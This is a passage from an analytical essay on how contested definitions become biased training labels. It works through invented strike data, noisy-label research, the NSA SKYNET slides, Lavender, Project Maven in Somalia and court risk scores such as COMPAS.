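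If *a* + *b* is less than 1, people who are more likely to be fighters are also more likely to be labeled militants, so the labels preserve the ranking. Among the men in the invented file, *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.95, so the labels shrink any difference in the probability of being a fighter to 0.05 of its size. If half the men were armed, and 90% of the armed men and 10% of the unarmed men were fighters, the labels would mark 99.5% of the armed men and 95.5% of the unarmed men as militants. This reduces an 80-point difference to 4 points. A model can still learn the smaller difference from a large file, but the usual 50% cut-off is far below both groups' rates. If the analysts had cleared nobody, *a* + *b* would equal 1, and the labels would contain no information about which men were fighters.

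In practice, evidence won't clear the same share of men in every group, and this can reverse the ranking. Suppose 400 of the men died near a town with reporters and a court, and 240 of them were fighters. Another 400 died in a remote valley, and 160 of them were fighters. All 20 of the cleared men died near the town, because nobody investigated in the valley.

| Place of death | Men who were fighters | Men labelled militant |
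|---|---|---|
| Near the town | 240 of 400 (60%) | 380 of 400 (95%) |
| Remote valley | 160 of 400 (40%) | 400 of 400 (100%) |

A model trained on this file will learn where people investigate deaths, so it will rank men in the valley as more likely to be militants, even though fewer of them were fighters.

Menon and colleagues work out how irregular errors can be before they do this kind of harm. The error rate can vary from case to case without changing the best yes-or-no classifier, provided that it is always below one half and doesn't depend on whether the true label is yes or no. The agency's rule breaks both conditions, since it mislabels 95% of male non-fighters but no fighters. Rankings of cases stay the same under different conditions, mainly that errors concentrate on cases that really are borderline. In one experiment, the researchers took images of handwritten sixes and sevens,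 discarded those closest to the boundary, flipped labels more often for the more confusable digits, and trained models to tell the two apart. With about 30% of the training labels wrong, the method they recommend still classified about 96% of clean test images correctly.

That describes annotators who struggle with hard cases fairly well. Giving unknown cases a default label causes different errors, which depend on whether anyone identified the body rather than on how closely the dead person resembled a fighter. Methods for repairing labels may not account for this. Chew and colleagues point out that these methods often assume labels flip at random, or at a constant rate for each class, because researchers know little about how real labelling errors arise.

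### Why more data does not help

Adding rows from the same agency reduces sampling error, so the model copies the rule more exactly. With 100 men, the share labelled as militants has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and with 10,000 men it falls to 0.16. Both estimates still centre on 97.5%, which is 47.5 points above the share who were fighters under the rival definition.

A theorem in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) covers a milder case, in which half the labels are correct and the rest contain a small systematic error tied to an irrelevant feature. When a model is fitted to all the data, its weight for that feature converges to a fixed, non-zero value as the data grows. Some error remains even after fine-tuning, a further round of training. A model trained on a subset of correct labels does approach the right answer as that subset grows, so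 the result depends on which labels the developer adds.

More data can also do harm when fairness checks rely on the recorded labels. In the census experiment by Li and colleagues, more data widened a gap that it seemed to narrow. They were studying active learning, in which an algorithm picks the cases that people label next, and they compared five ways of picking, three of which aim to reduce gaps between groups. One of these, adaptive sampling, repeatedly checks which group the model serves worse and picks more cases from that group. In the census data, a method like this would pick extra cases from men, because the recorded labels wrongly suggested that the model served men worse.

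Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with labels from real people. They used 1,471 Twitter posts, each of which about ten crowd workers had judged offensive or not. Their target was an earlier majority vote by workers who had been told to judge words in context. For each post, they recorded only the label from the worker whose accuracy differed most between posts in African American English and other posts. As the model acquired more labels, its accuracy gap between the two kinds of post shrank towards zero when measured against the recorded labels but grew when measured against the target. A developer who used the recorded labels to choose the fairest of the five methods would have picked one that appeared to be the least fair against the target.

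Li and colleagues designed this experiment as a worst case, using one label per post from the most skewed worker available, and they accept that the majority vote may be biased too. The experiment is good evidence that the harm can occur with real annotators' labels, but weak evidence of how large the harm usually is.

### Deleting sex and age

If the agency's rule depends on sex and age, deleting those two columns before training does not remove the rule's effect on the labels. In the invented file, a deletion that left nothing to separate men from women and children would make the model worse. The model would output 78% for all 1,000 people and flag every one of them, and its agreement with the rival definition would fall from 60% to 40%.

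The deletion usually fails because other columns reveal the same information. Height, clothing, gait and companions would all help a model infer sex and age from drone footage. Similarly, a hiring model at Amazon reportedly penalised CVs containing terms such as "women's".

Isley, Gaebler and Goel measured the effect in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as correct. They then created biased labels by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of *b* points each, with *b* ranging from 0 to 2.5. They left gender out of the inputs and trained models to predict the biased scores from text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a document's content.

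It made little difference. Given one application from a man and one from a woman, a model could use the embeddings to identify the man's application 99.6% of the time. When *b* was 2.5, hardly any women remained in the top 20%. The average true score of that group also fell, because less qualified men had displaced more qualified women.

Isley and colleagues also derive how much of the bias gets through. They define a model's bias as the average difference in predicted score between a male-presenting and a female-presenting version of the same application. In their set-up,

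bias = baseline bias + 2*b* × (how strongly the inputs reveal gender).

The last factor, estimated at 0.912, ranges from 0 if changing an application's presentation has no effect on a model's prediction of the applicant's gender to 1 if it changes the prediction completely. The baseline bias, from a model trained on the unaltered scores, was −0.67, slightly against men. With *b* at 1, a man's application would score about 1.2 points higher than an otherwise identical one from a woman, even though nobody gave the model the applicants' genders.

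The researchers then rewrote the applications to remove names, pronouns, gendered titles and similar clues. Models could still distinguish men's applications from women's 81.2% of the time, using subtler patterns in the text. A model trained on the rewritten applications can therefore still favour men. A test that swapped only names and pronouns would miss this bias, because the rewriting turns the male and female versions of an application into the same text.

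Some developers go further and remove everything correlated with the group. The model then has to select the same share of each group, which penalises whichever group is better qualified. With the strike file, the model would have to flag women and children at the same rate as men.

### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when label errors are systematic, adding a feature to a model can improve its predictions of the label but worsen its predictions of the true outcome. Developers often include every feature they have, expecting the useless ones to have no effect. This does no harm if the label equals the true outcome plus random noise unrelated to the features.

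Call the features already in the model *X* and the candidate *Z*, and measure error as the average squared distance from the true outcome. Their theorem amounts to

error with *Z* − error without *Z* = (extra variation in the label that *Z* explains) − 2 × (covariance between the full model's output and the true outcome, among people with the same *X*).

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is the improvement that a developer sees on held-out data. If the covariance is zero or negative, error against the truth rises by at least that amount. For a model whose output is linear in *Z*, adding *Z* therefore makes predictions of the truth worse if, among people with the same *X*, *Z* is positively correlated with the label but negatively correlated or uncorrelated with the true outcome. Even if *Z* is positively correlated with both, adding it makes predictions worse whenever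 its covariance with the truth is less than half its covariance with the label.

The main illustration is policing. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police catch a larger share of offences there, so that person has probably committed fewer offences and is likely to commit fewer in future, but is still more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to a model trained on arrests therefore improves its forecasts of arrests but shifts its forecasts of offending in the wrong direction.

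Zanger-Tishler and colleagues first checked this in a synthetic model. They set the effect of neighbourhood on arrest, the effect of offending on arrest, and the persistence of offending over time all to 0.4. Suppose neighbourhood has no effect on offending. By the formulas in their supplement, among people with equal records, neighbourhood then has a covariance of about 0.31 with future arrests and −0.064 with future offending.

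They then turned to 25,918 felony cases from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. A simple model predicted rearrest from age and past arrests, and a fuller one also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. No record exists of who really reoffended, so the researchers simulated it with the probability

logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + *ρZ*),

where logit⁻¹ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and *Z* is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise. The unknown is *ρ*, the difference in offending between districts among people of the same age and record. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests in an ordinary district, the formula gives a 43% chance of reoffending. In a heavily policed district the chance is 31% if *ρ* is −0.5, and 55% if *ρ* is 0.5.

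The simple model identified the simulated reoffenders better whenever *ρ* was negative, and the fuller model did better once *ρ* was sufficiently positive. Whether to include the district therefore depends on *ρ*, which can't be determined from the arrest file. The simulation doesn't establish that leaving out the district improves real risk scores. Someone who believes that offending is much more common in heavily policed districts, even among people with equal records, could reasonably include it.

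Their health example is stronger evidence because it includes a measure of the target. Using a synthetic version of the hospital data behind the cost-for-need case, they trained two models to predict future costs. One used all 150 available features, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. They then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases a year later. Whatever the size of the care programme, the smaller model identified more of these patients and enrolled more Black patients. The admissions study found the same pattern. Models built on the full text embeddings predicted the biased scores better, but the true scores worse, than models restricted to criteria that admissions staff considered relevant.

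In the strike file, remoteness is a feature of this kind. Adding it would help to predict the label, because nobody clears the dead in the valley. But it would also make the classifier more likely to label the men killed there as fighters, even though they were less likely to be fighters than the other men in the file.

### When the rule and the concept agree in training

The rule and the rival definition have so far disagreed on hundreds of training cases, but they can also agree on all of them. Suppose that an agency's first file comes from raids on remote camps, where every man was an armed fighter and everyone else was an unarmed woman or child. "Man" and "fighter" then pick out the same rows. A model that follows either one fits the labels perfectly, and both would score the same on held-out people from the same camps. In a market town, where most men aren't fighters, the two models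 would disagree about most of the men.

Whether the model learns the counting rule or actual membership of an armed group depends on things other than the labels, including which features were recorded. Analysts can apply a counting rule only to what they can see, so the features it uses are usually in the file, but evidence of membership often isn't. If the file contains sex and age but nothing about weapons or orders, the model can learn only the rule.

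When the file contains both kinds of evidence, the training method affects how much weight each gets. Ridge regression, the method used in the admissions study, penalizes the squares of the model's weights. If the "male" and "armed" columns are identical in training, splitting the weight equally between them gives the smallest penalty, so an unarmed man in the market town gets half the score of an armed one. If the file also has columns for height and clothing that match sex perfectly, three of the four columns indicate that someone is male, and the unarmed man gets three-quarters of the score, even though the labels are the same.

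Neural networks have no such simple formula. They often rely on whichever feature is easiest to extract. A single video frame may be enough to guess someone's sex and age, while establishing membership of an armed group might take weeks of surveillance. Earlier training also matters, because a model that already has some concept of a fighter may need less evidence to use it. Whether a language model keeps that competing concept after learning the agency's labels is a separate question.

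New cases from the same agency will break the tie in favour of the rule. Suppose the next file includes a few unarmed men from the town, whom the analysts labelled militants by default. Now only "male" still fits every row. With a light penalty, even a handful of such rows moves nearly all the weight onto being male.

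## Targeting systems built from an agency's own lists

Leaked slides and press investigations describe models trained on an agency's lists of suspects. The contested definition enters these models when the agency decides whom to list. No public document found so far shows that anyone has trained a model on the real casualty counts from signature strikes, so any link between those counts and a targeting system is an inference.

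### How a seed list defines a category

When an intelligence agency has only a seed list of people it considers members of an armed group, the simplest way to train a model is to label everyone on the list positive and everyone else negative. The model's output for a person with features *x* then approaches the share of such people who are on the list. If the list contains only real members, that share is

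P(listed | *x*) = P(member | *x*) · P(listed | member, *x*).

The second factor depends on how the agency finds people. Suppose it has listed 10% of the members who use mobile phones but only 1% of those who avoid them. A phone user will then score ten times as high as a phone avoider who is equally likely to be a member. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a similar case. A dataset can correctly record which terrorist cells a military has targeted in a region and still be skewed, because the military watched some places and groups more closely than others.

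If the list also includes people who don't belong to the group, the model learns to find more people like them. Suppose 90% of civil defence workers, who fight fires and dig people out of rubble, often call an emergency switchboard at night, but only 2% of fighters and 2% of everyone else do. If the list contains 1,000 fighters and no one else, the calls don't help predict who is on it, because they are as common on the list as off it. If 200 of the 1,000 are civil defence workers instead, 19.6% of the people on the list make such calls, nearly ten times the rate elsewhere. The model will then give a higher score to anyone who makes them, including a hospital dispatcher whom nobody would call a militant.

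### SKYNET: seven courier phones

The most detailed public record of a system like this is a presentation by the US National Security Agency (NSA), dated June 2012. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces its 20 slides, and the ACLU also hosts a copy. NSA analysts wanted to find couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They had a few known courier phones and looked for people who used phones in similar ways, using metadata, such as when and where a phone connects, rather than the content of calls. They scored about 55 million phone identities that had appeared in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. One measure, the number of different cell towers a phone had used, showed that the couriers travelled more than most people.

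The known examples were seven pairs of phone number and SIM identity. For comparison, the analysts drew 100,000 phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a target. The military-age-male rule makes the opposite assumption about unknown cases. The analysts' assumption does little harm in training, because even if Pakistan had 1,000 undiscovered couriers, a random draw of that size would include only about two. But it also means that any high-scoring phone from the random draw counts as a "false alarm", even if it belongs to an undiscovered courier. The slides describe no attempt to find out who the owners were.

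The analysts tested each detector by holding out one courier phone at a time, training on the rest, and scoring the phone they had held out. Their first detector averaged the couriers' features and looked for phones close to that average. They then used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. To get more positive examples, they searched NSA reports for the terms "S2I11" and "courier" and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. They reported false-alarm rates at the cut-off where each detector missed half of the couriers. Applied to all 55 million phones, those rates would mean the following.

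| Detector | False-alarm rate | False alarms among 55 million phones |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average courier, all features | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest, known couriers only | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest, extra positives added | 0.008% | 4,400 |

The usefulness of the last detector depends on the number of couriers, which nobody knew. If there were 1,000, it would find 500 of them among 4,900 flagged phones, so about 10% of the flagged phones would belong to couriers. If there were 100, only about 1% would. Analysts could examine only the highest scores and accept that they would miss more couriers, so the 4,400 figure is not a count of people whom the NSA treated as suspects.

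The rates are unreliable because they depend on so few phones. A rate of 0.008% means eight of the 100,000 random phones, and with only seven couriers, each one found or missed changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points. Another slide sorts phones by similarity across 80 features and includes the note that the al-Qaeda groups "mostly stay together". If some of the seven phones belonged to the same group, training on some of them made the others easier to find than an unrelated courier's phone would be.

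The extra positives also changed what the label meant. A phone number can appear in a report about couriers because its owner is one, because a courier once called it, or because an analyst was ruling the owner out. The analysts then chose among these numbers partly by travel pattern, the kind of behaviour the model used to make its predictions. The seven known couriers also travelled a lot, so adding more examples of heavy travellers could lower the false-alarm rate even if few of the new people were couriers. But the mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by each test courier's position in the ranking, got slightly worse, falling from about 1/10 to 1/14.

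### Checking the model against the agency's targets

The analysts also ran the detectors on all 55 million phones and counted how many of the highest-scoring ones the NSA had already "tasked", or selected for surveillance.

| Training data | Tasked phones in the top 100 | Tasked phones in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Known couriers | 1 | 5 |
| Known couriers and extra positives | 6 | 21 |

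One slide describes the 21 as a sign that the team was "on the right track", and the closing slide calls the high number "hopefully indicative" of good performance outside the test. Six tasked phones in the top 100 is 46 times what random choice would produce, so the model's ranking did overlap with the agency's earlier suspicions. If the NSA had tasked some of those phones for unrelated reasons, such as an intercepted conversation about delivering a message, the overlap would be evidence that the model worked.

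But a tasked phone did not necessarily belong to a courier. The random baseline implies that the NSA had tasked about 1.3 of every 1,000 active phones in Pakistan. If that rate held for all 55 million phones, the NSA would have tasked about 70,000, surely far more than the number of couriers al-Qaeda's leaders had. The NSA may also have tasked some people because they travelled often between certain cities. A model that selects for frequent travel would then flag them again, whether or not the original suspicion was right. The extra training phones could also raise the count, since they came from the NSA's own reports and the slides do not show whether the analysts excluded them from the count.

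The other 94 phones in the top 100 could have belonged to undiscovered couriers or to innocent people who travelled a lot. The presentation lists such phones as discoveries, under a heading about finding "many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns" (a selector is an identifier such as a phone number). If tasked phones count as confirmation of the model and untasked ones count as discoveries, no high-scoring phone can count as a mistake. The team would have had to investigate some of the untasked phones' owners to tell discoveries from mistakes.

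The slides contain one example of how the mistake might happen. The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan. The slide lists his number in TIDE, an American government database of suspected terrorists, and records that he worked for the broadcaster Al Jazeera. A reporter who covers armed groups may well travel much like their couriers. His TIDE entry could seem to confirm his score, but it shows only that officials had suspected him too.

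The slides do not establish that SKYNET caused the deaths of innocent people in drone strikes, though some later press coverage suggested it had. They report an experiment and preliminary findings, and describe neither a strike nor a procedure for using scores to order one. An agency looking for al-Qaeda's leaders might also prefer to follow a courier rather than kill him. Other evidence could still connect the program to strikes, but no one can calculate a death toll from the false-alarm rates.

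### Lavender and the meaning of "Hamas operative"

Reporting from Gaza connects a list more directly to bombing. *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, describes a system that the Israeli army used to rate almost every resident from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant. It was designed to mark members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and was trained on data about known members. The account relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Meyer (2024) notes in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war* that *Fortune*, which published the article, could not verify what they said.

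The use of the general method is better documented. In a 2023 lecture, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to people on lists of known militants. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. It identifies the technique as positive-unlabelled learning, which means training from a seed list, and considers it inadequate for choosing lawful targets because so many data points are unconfirmed.

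Israel's military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups". Human Rights Watch warns that if Lavender's training data used definitions that broad, the model's outputs would reflect them, though it has no evidence that the army used this particular definition.

A source who had worked with the data scientists who trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. He argued that even if one considered these workers legitimate targets, training on their communications would make the system more likely to select other civilians by mistake. The switchboard calls in the example above have the same effect. His account would explain why Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, as the officers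 reported, but the claim about the training data comes from him alone.

A senior officer, identified only as B., said the number of people marked, which peaked at 37,000, depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". With a broader definition, he said, the machine began to mark civil defence staff and police officers. An agency can widen the category in two ways. It can lower the cut-off score, which lets in people who resemble the seed list less closely, and an officer can reverse that in a moment. It can also add civil defence workers to the seed list, which raises the scores of people like them. Undoing this change would take retraining on a different list, because some of these people may score as high as fighters and a stricter cut-off won't necessarily remove them.

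### What the 10% error rate measured

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They found it 90% accurate at identifying "affiliation with Hamas", and the army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking into each case, according to +972 Magazine's sources. Elsewhere the article describes the remaining 10% as people who were not members of Hamas's military wing. Affiliation with Hamas is a broader category than membership in its military wing, because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed civilians.

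Suppose that 1,000 marked people include 750 members of Hamas's military wing, 150 civilian employees of Hamas-run ministries and 100 people with no connection to Hamas. Checkers would find an error rate of 10% if they asked whether each person was affiliated with Hamas, but 25% if they asked whether each person belonged to the military wing. That difference is much larger than the sampling error, which is about three percentage points either way for a sample of 400. It is unclear from the published account which question the checkers asked, so 10% is probably best read as a lower bound on the share who were not fighters.

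An error rate of 10% would mean 3,700 people on the peak list of 37,000. But a rate measured at one threshold doesn't necessarily hold at another. B. said that they attacked at a lower threshold on days when they ran out of targets, and each lowering adds people whom the model rates as less likely to belong to the military wing. The error rate also covers only people whom Lavender marked, so it doesn't measure how many members of the military wing the system missed.

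The final check on junior targets could not catch this kind of error. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds confirming that a marked person was a man, on the assumption that the military wings had no women. The check could spare a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but it would always confirm a male civil defence worker as a target. One officer defended the practice by arguing that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant, so the army had to accept a margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Both arguments depend on an error rate measured against the right definition, because officers cannot judge whether a margin of error is acceptable without knowing whom it covers.

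In a response to the *Guardian*, the Israeli army denied using any AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. It also said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition.

Part of this disagreement is about how officers used the system, and written directives can't show whether officers followed them. The army's denial that it uses any system to predict who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with the Unit 8200 lecture, which described ranking people by their similarity to known militants. The army could have stopped using that tool after the lecture, but it did not say so in its response.

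In its response, the IDF also defines a lawful target as a member of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or a person who takes a direct part in hostilities. Working for a Hamas-run ministry does not by itself meet that definition. If the source's account of the training data is right, Lavender's seed list was broader than this definition, so someone could object to the list without rejecting the army's view of the law.

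A contested definition built into training labels may not count as bias in the usual sense. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, which draws on a workshop of 15 experts in February 2025, lists labelling among the places where bias can enter. But it defines bias as a system being *unintentionally* inclined towards or against certain people, systemically and unfairly. If a team chose to count civil defence workers as operatives, a model that marked more of them as operatives would be doing what the team intended. Using representative datasets, as the report recommends, wouldn't change the team's definition of an operative. Blanchard and Bruun's earlier paper suggests a wording that fits better, because it covers skewed performance that leads to unjustifiably different treatment, regardless of intent.

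### Project Maven in Somalia

Lavender's critics had to rely on insiders because outsiders could not see its outputs. Another approach is to check whether civilian harm changed when a military introduced AI. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, includes computer vision that picks out people and vehicles in drone video. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an analysis for Airwars, reports that Maven reached an airbase in Somalia in December 2017 and that its models first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results, and the last row here is derived from them.

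| Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, the 153 strikes in the second period would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but roughly 9 strikes did so in the first period and just over 30 in the second, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

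Other things changed besides Maven. As Bot Mutiny relays the analysis, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before Maven arrived. Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, but his administration loosened those rules. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could increase both the number of strikes and the harm from each. Comparing them with similar strikes that did not use Maven would help, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. In one exception, in February 2024, a US Central Command official said that machine learning had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq. Airwars reports that the Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty from those strikes.

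*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), the version of the analysis published by The Intercept, concludes that no evidence supports advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this modest conclusion. Palantir, which supplies the main Maven software, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the Somalia figures show no sign of such an effect.

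Even an accurate estimate of Maven's effect on deaths would not show how much of that effect came from its labels. Even with perfect labels, faster targeting could raise deaths by producing more strikes, and poor detection could raise them too. According to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, though she does not give that figure for Somalia. To measure the effect of the labels, researchers would have to train models on the same footage under different labelling rules and compare what each one flags.

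A label can also be right while the decision that follows it is wrong. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the model correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was treating the people inside as enemies.

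A contested category could enter the training data more directly if annotators labelled people in the footage as threats or fighters. SIPRI gives the example of a model trained on data that portrays the enemy as groups of young men carrying weapons. Such a model might misclassify men who are hunting or firing guns at a celebration. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a scenario in which software classifies people loading a truck as "military-aged males" from their size and gait. Both scenarios are hypothetical, and neither is evidence that the people who labelled Maven's footage used such categories.

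## Arrest records and the "high-risk" defendant

The makers of court risk scores publish their definitions, which armies rarely do for their lists, so outsiders can work out how many people each definition affects. American judges and probation officers use these scores to help decide whom to release before trial and how closely to supervise people on probation. By 2019, more than 60% of Americans lived in places that used such tools for pretrial decisions, according to figures that Liu and colleagues cite. Whether a score marks someone as "high-risk" depends on the event it predicts, the period it covers, and the cutoffs between risk bands.

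### Who counts as high-risk

Northpointe, the company that built COMPAS, scores each person from 1 to 10 by ranking them against a norm group of other offenders. Its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) classes scores of 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Each agency chooses its own norm group, such as prisoners or people on probation, so the same answers can put someone in different bands. A person whose raw score is higher than those of 75% of people on probation but only 65% of prisoners would get an 8 (high) when compared with people on probation and a 7 (medium) when compared with prisoners.

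COMPAS also has separate scales for general and violent reoffending. *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study* (Lansing, 2012) followed 16,303 people who began probation outside New York City in 2009. Its tables show how many of them would count as high-risk under different definitions.

| Definition of "high-risk" | People who meet it | Rearrested for any offence within two years |
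|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 on the general scale | 5,522 (34%) | 54% |
| 8 to 10 on the violence scale | 2,979 (18%) | 45% |
| 10 on the general scale | 2,031 (12%) | 64% |
| 8 to 10 on both scales | 1,529 (9%) | 57% |

Of the 5,522 people who were high-risk on the general scale, 2,443 had the lowest possible score for violence. Another 641 people were high-risk for violence but low-risk on the general scale. These figures come from an older violence scale that gave the lowest score to everyone without a history of violence. The state later revised that scale to improve its accuracy. Lansing did not report rates of violent rearrest, so the table can't show which people went on to hurt someone.

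The cut-off between medium and high risk also matters. The rearrest rate was 36% for people who scored 7 on the general scale, 43% for those who scored 8 and 64% for those who scored 10. The rate therefore differs much less between scores of 7 and 8, where the label changes from medium to high, than between scores of 8 and 10, which are both labelled high.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed for pretrial decisions, predicts different events. Earlier pretrial tools combined the risk of missing court and the risk of new crime into one score, according to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*. The PSA gives each risk its own score from 1 to 6 and adds a flag for violence, as APPR's *PSA Research Summary* (2021) explains. (APPR is a project that supports courts in using the tool.)

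APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) gives the exact definitions. A missed court date counts if the court responds to it, for instance by issuing a warrant. A new arrest counts if the offence could lead to jail, even if the police only issue a citation. An arrest counts as violent only if the offence is on the jurisdiction's own list, so the same arrest may count as violent in one place but not in another.

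Staff count a defendant's earlier missed court dates even when the defendant says they were in hospital or may never have received the summons. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, object to calling missed court dates "flight risk", because many people miss court over work, transport or scheduling problems. Someone who would have come after a text-message reminder gets the same label as someone who fled the state.

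The PSA's makers have renamed one of its outcomes. *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) uses the term "new criminal activity", while the 2022 manual uses "new criminal arrest", which better describes what the records contain.

COMPAS covers two years, but the PSA covers only the time until the case ends. If arrests came at a steady rate, the 54% two-year rearrest rate in New York's general high-risk band would be about 18% over six months. Because the label depends on so many choices, it means very different things in different places. Bao and colleagues cite a comparison of several tools in which the predicted chance of rearrest for "high-risk" people ranged from 10% to 42%.

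### Violent offences and the chance of arrest

To make an arrest, police must learn of an offence and find a suspect. In 2019, they learned of only about two in five violent victimisations in the United States, according to a national survey of victims. Researchers who test risk scores often prefer arrests for violent crime, which they consider the least biased record available. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined that belief using FBI data on about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. The data include incidents that did not lead to an arrest, so the researchers could calculate how often police made an arrest for offences they knew about.

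| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

The lower arrest rate for Black offenders comes mostly from differences between places. In Tennessee, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area, the rates for Black and white offenders were similar. But Memphis accounted for 51% of the state's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, which pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders.

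Fogliato and colleagues then used regression to adjust for recorded circumstances such as weapons, injuries and the relationship between victim and offender. White offenders still had about 27% higher odds of arrest for robbery, but only 3% to 4% higher odds for assault, and the differences for rape and murder were not statistically significant. The size and sometimes the direction of these estimates depended on which incidents were included. In simple assaults and rapes with Black victims, for example, white offenders appeared less likely to be arrested.

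The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. Differences in how agencies record crime could also contribute. The data do not show which explanation is right. They also exclude unreported offences and classify most Hispanic people as white.

Differences in arrest rates between places are a problem for a risk score whatever their cause. Someone who commits one simple assault that the police know about has a 54% chance of being labeled "rearrested" in Nashville and a 26% chance in Memphis. If every assault within a city carried the same independent chance of arrest, someone in Memphis would have to commit between two and three assaults to be as likely to be arrested as someone who commits one in Nashville. A model trained on arrests from both cities would therefore tend to underestimate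 reoffending among the kinds of people who are more common in Memphis. It would also underestimate reoffending by rapists compared with people who commit assault, because police make arrests in so few rape cases.

### Drug offences and police patrols

Drug offences seem to show the opposite racial pattern. Buyers and sellers rarely report each other, so the police mostly find drug crime where they look for it. Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe a Seattle study in which Beckett and colleagues used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs, then compared the estimates with arrests. Black people who delivered drugs were arrested at a higher rate than white people who did, because of where the police concentrated their resources.

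In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac estimated drug use across Oakland, California, by applying public health survey data to a synthetic population of the city. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reuses Lum and Isaac's data for three areas.

| Area of Oakland | Incidents in police records | Estimated drug use, incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
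| Most recorded incidents | 609 | 3.69 |
| Second most | 379 | 2.82 |
| Chosen at random | 7 | 2.36 |

The first area had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the randomly chosen one, but only 1.6 times the estimated drug use. Some of this difference may be real, since street dealing could be much more concentrated than use, and people may not answer surveys about drugs truthfully. But a model trained on the police records would learn that the areas are very different, even though their residents probably use drugs at fairly similar rates.

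A score that predicts any rearrest combines these offences. In Lansing's data, drug offences made up 35% of first rearrests among people on probation for drug crimes, and 10% among those on probation for other, non-traffic crimes. If arrests understate violent offending by Black people and overstate their drug offending, a general score could overstate or understate their risk of reoffending, depending on the mix of offences.

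### The 2016 dispute over COMPAS

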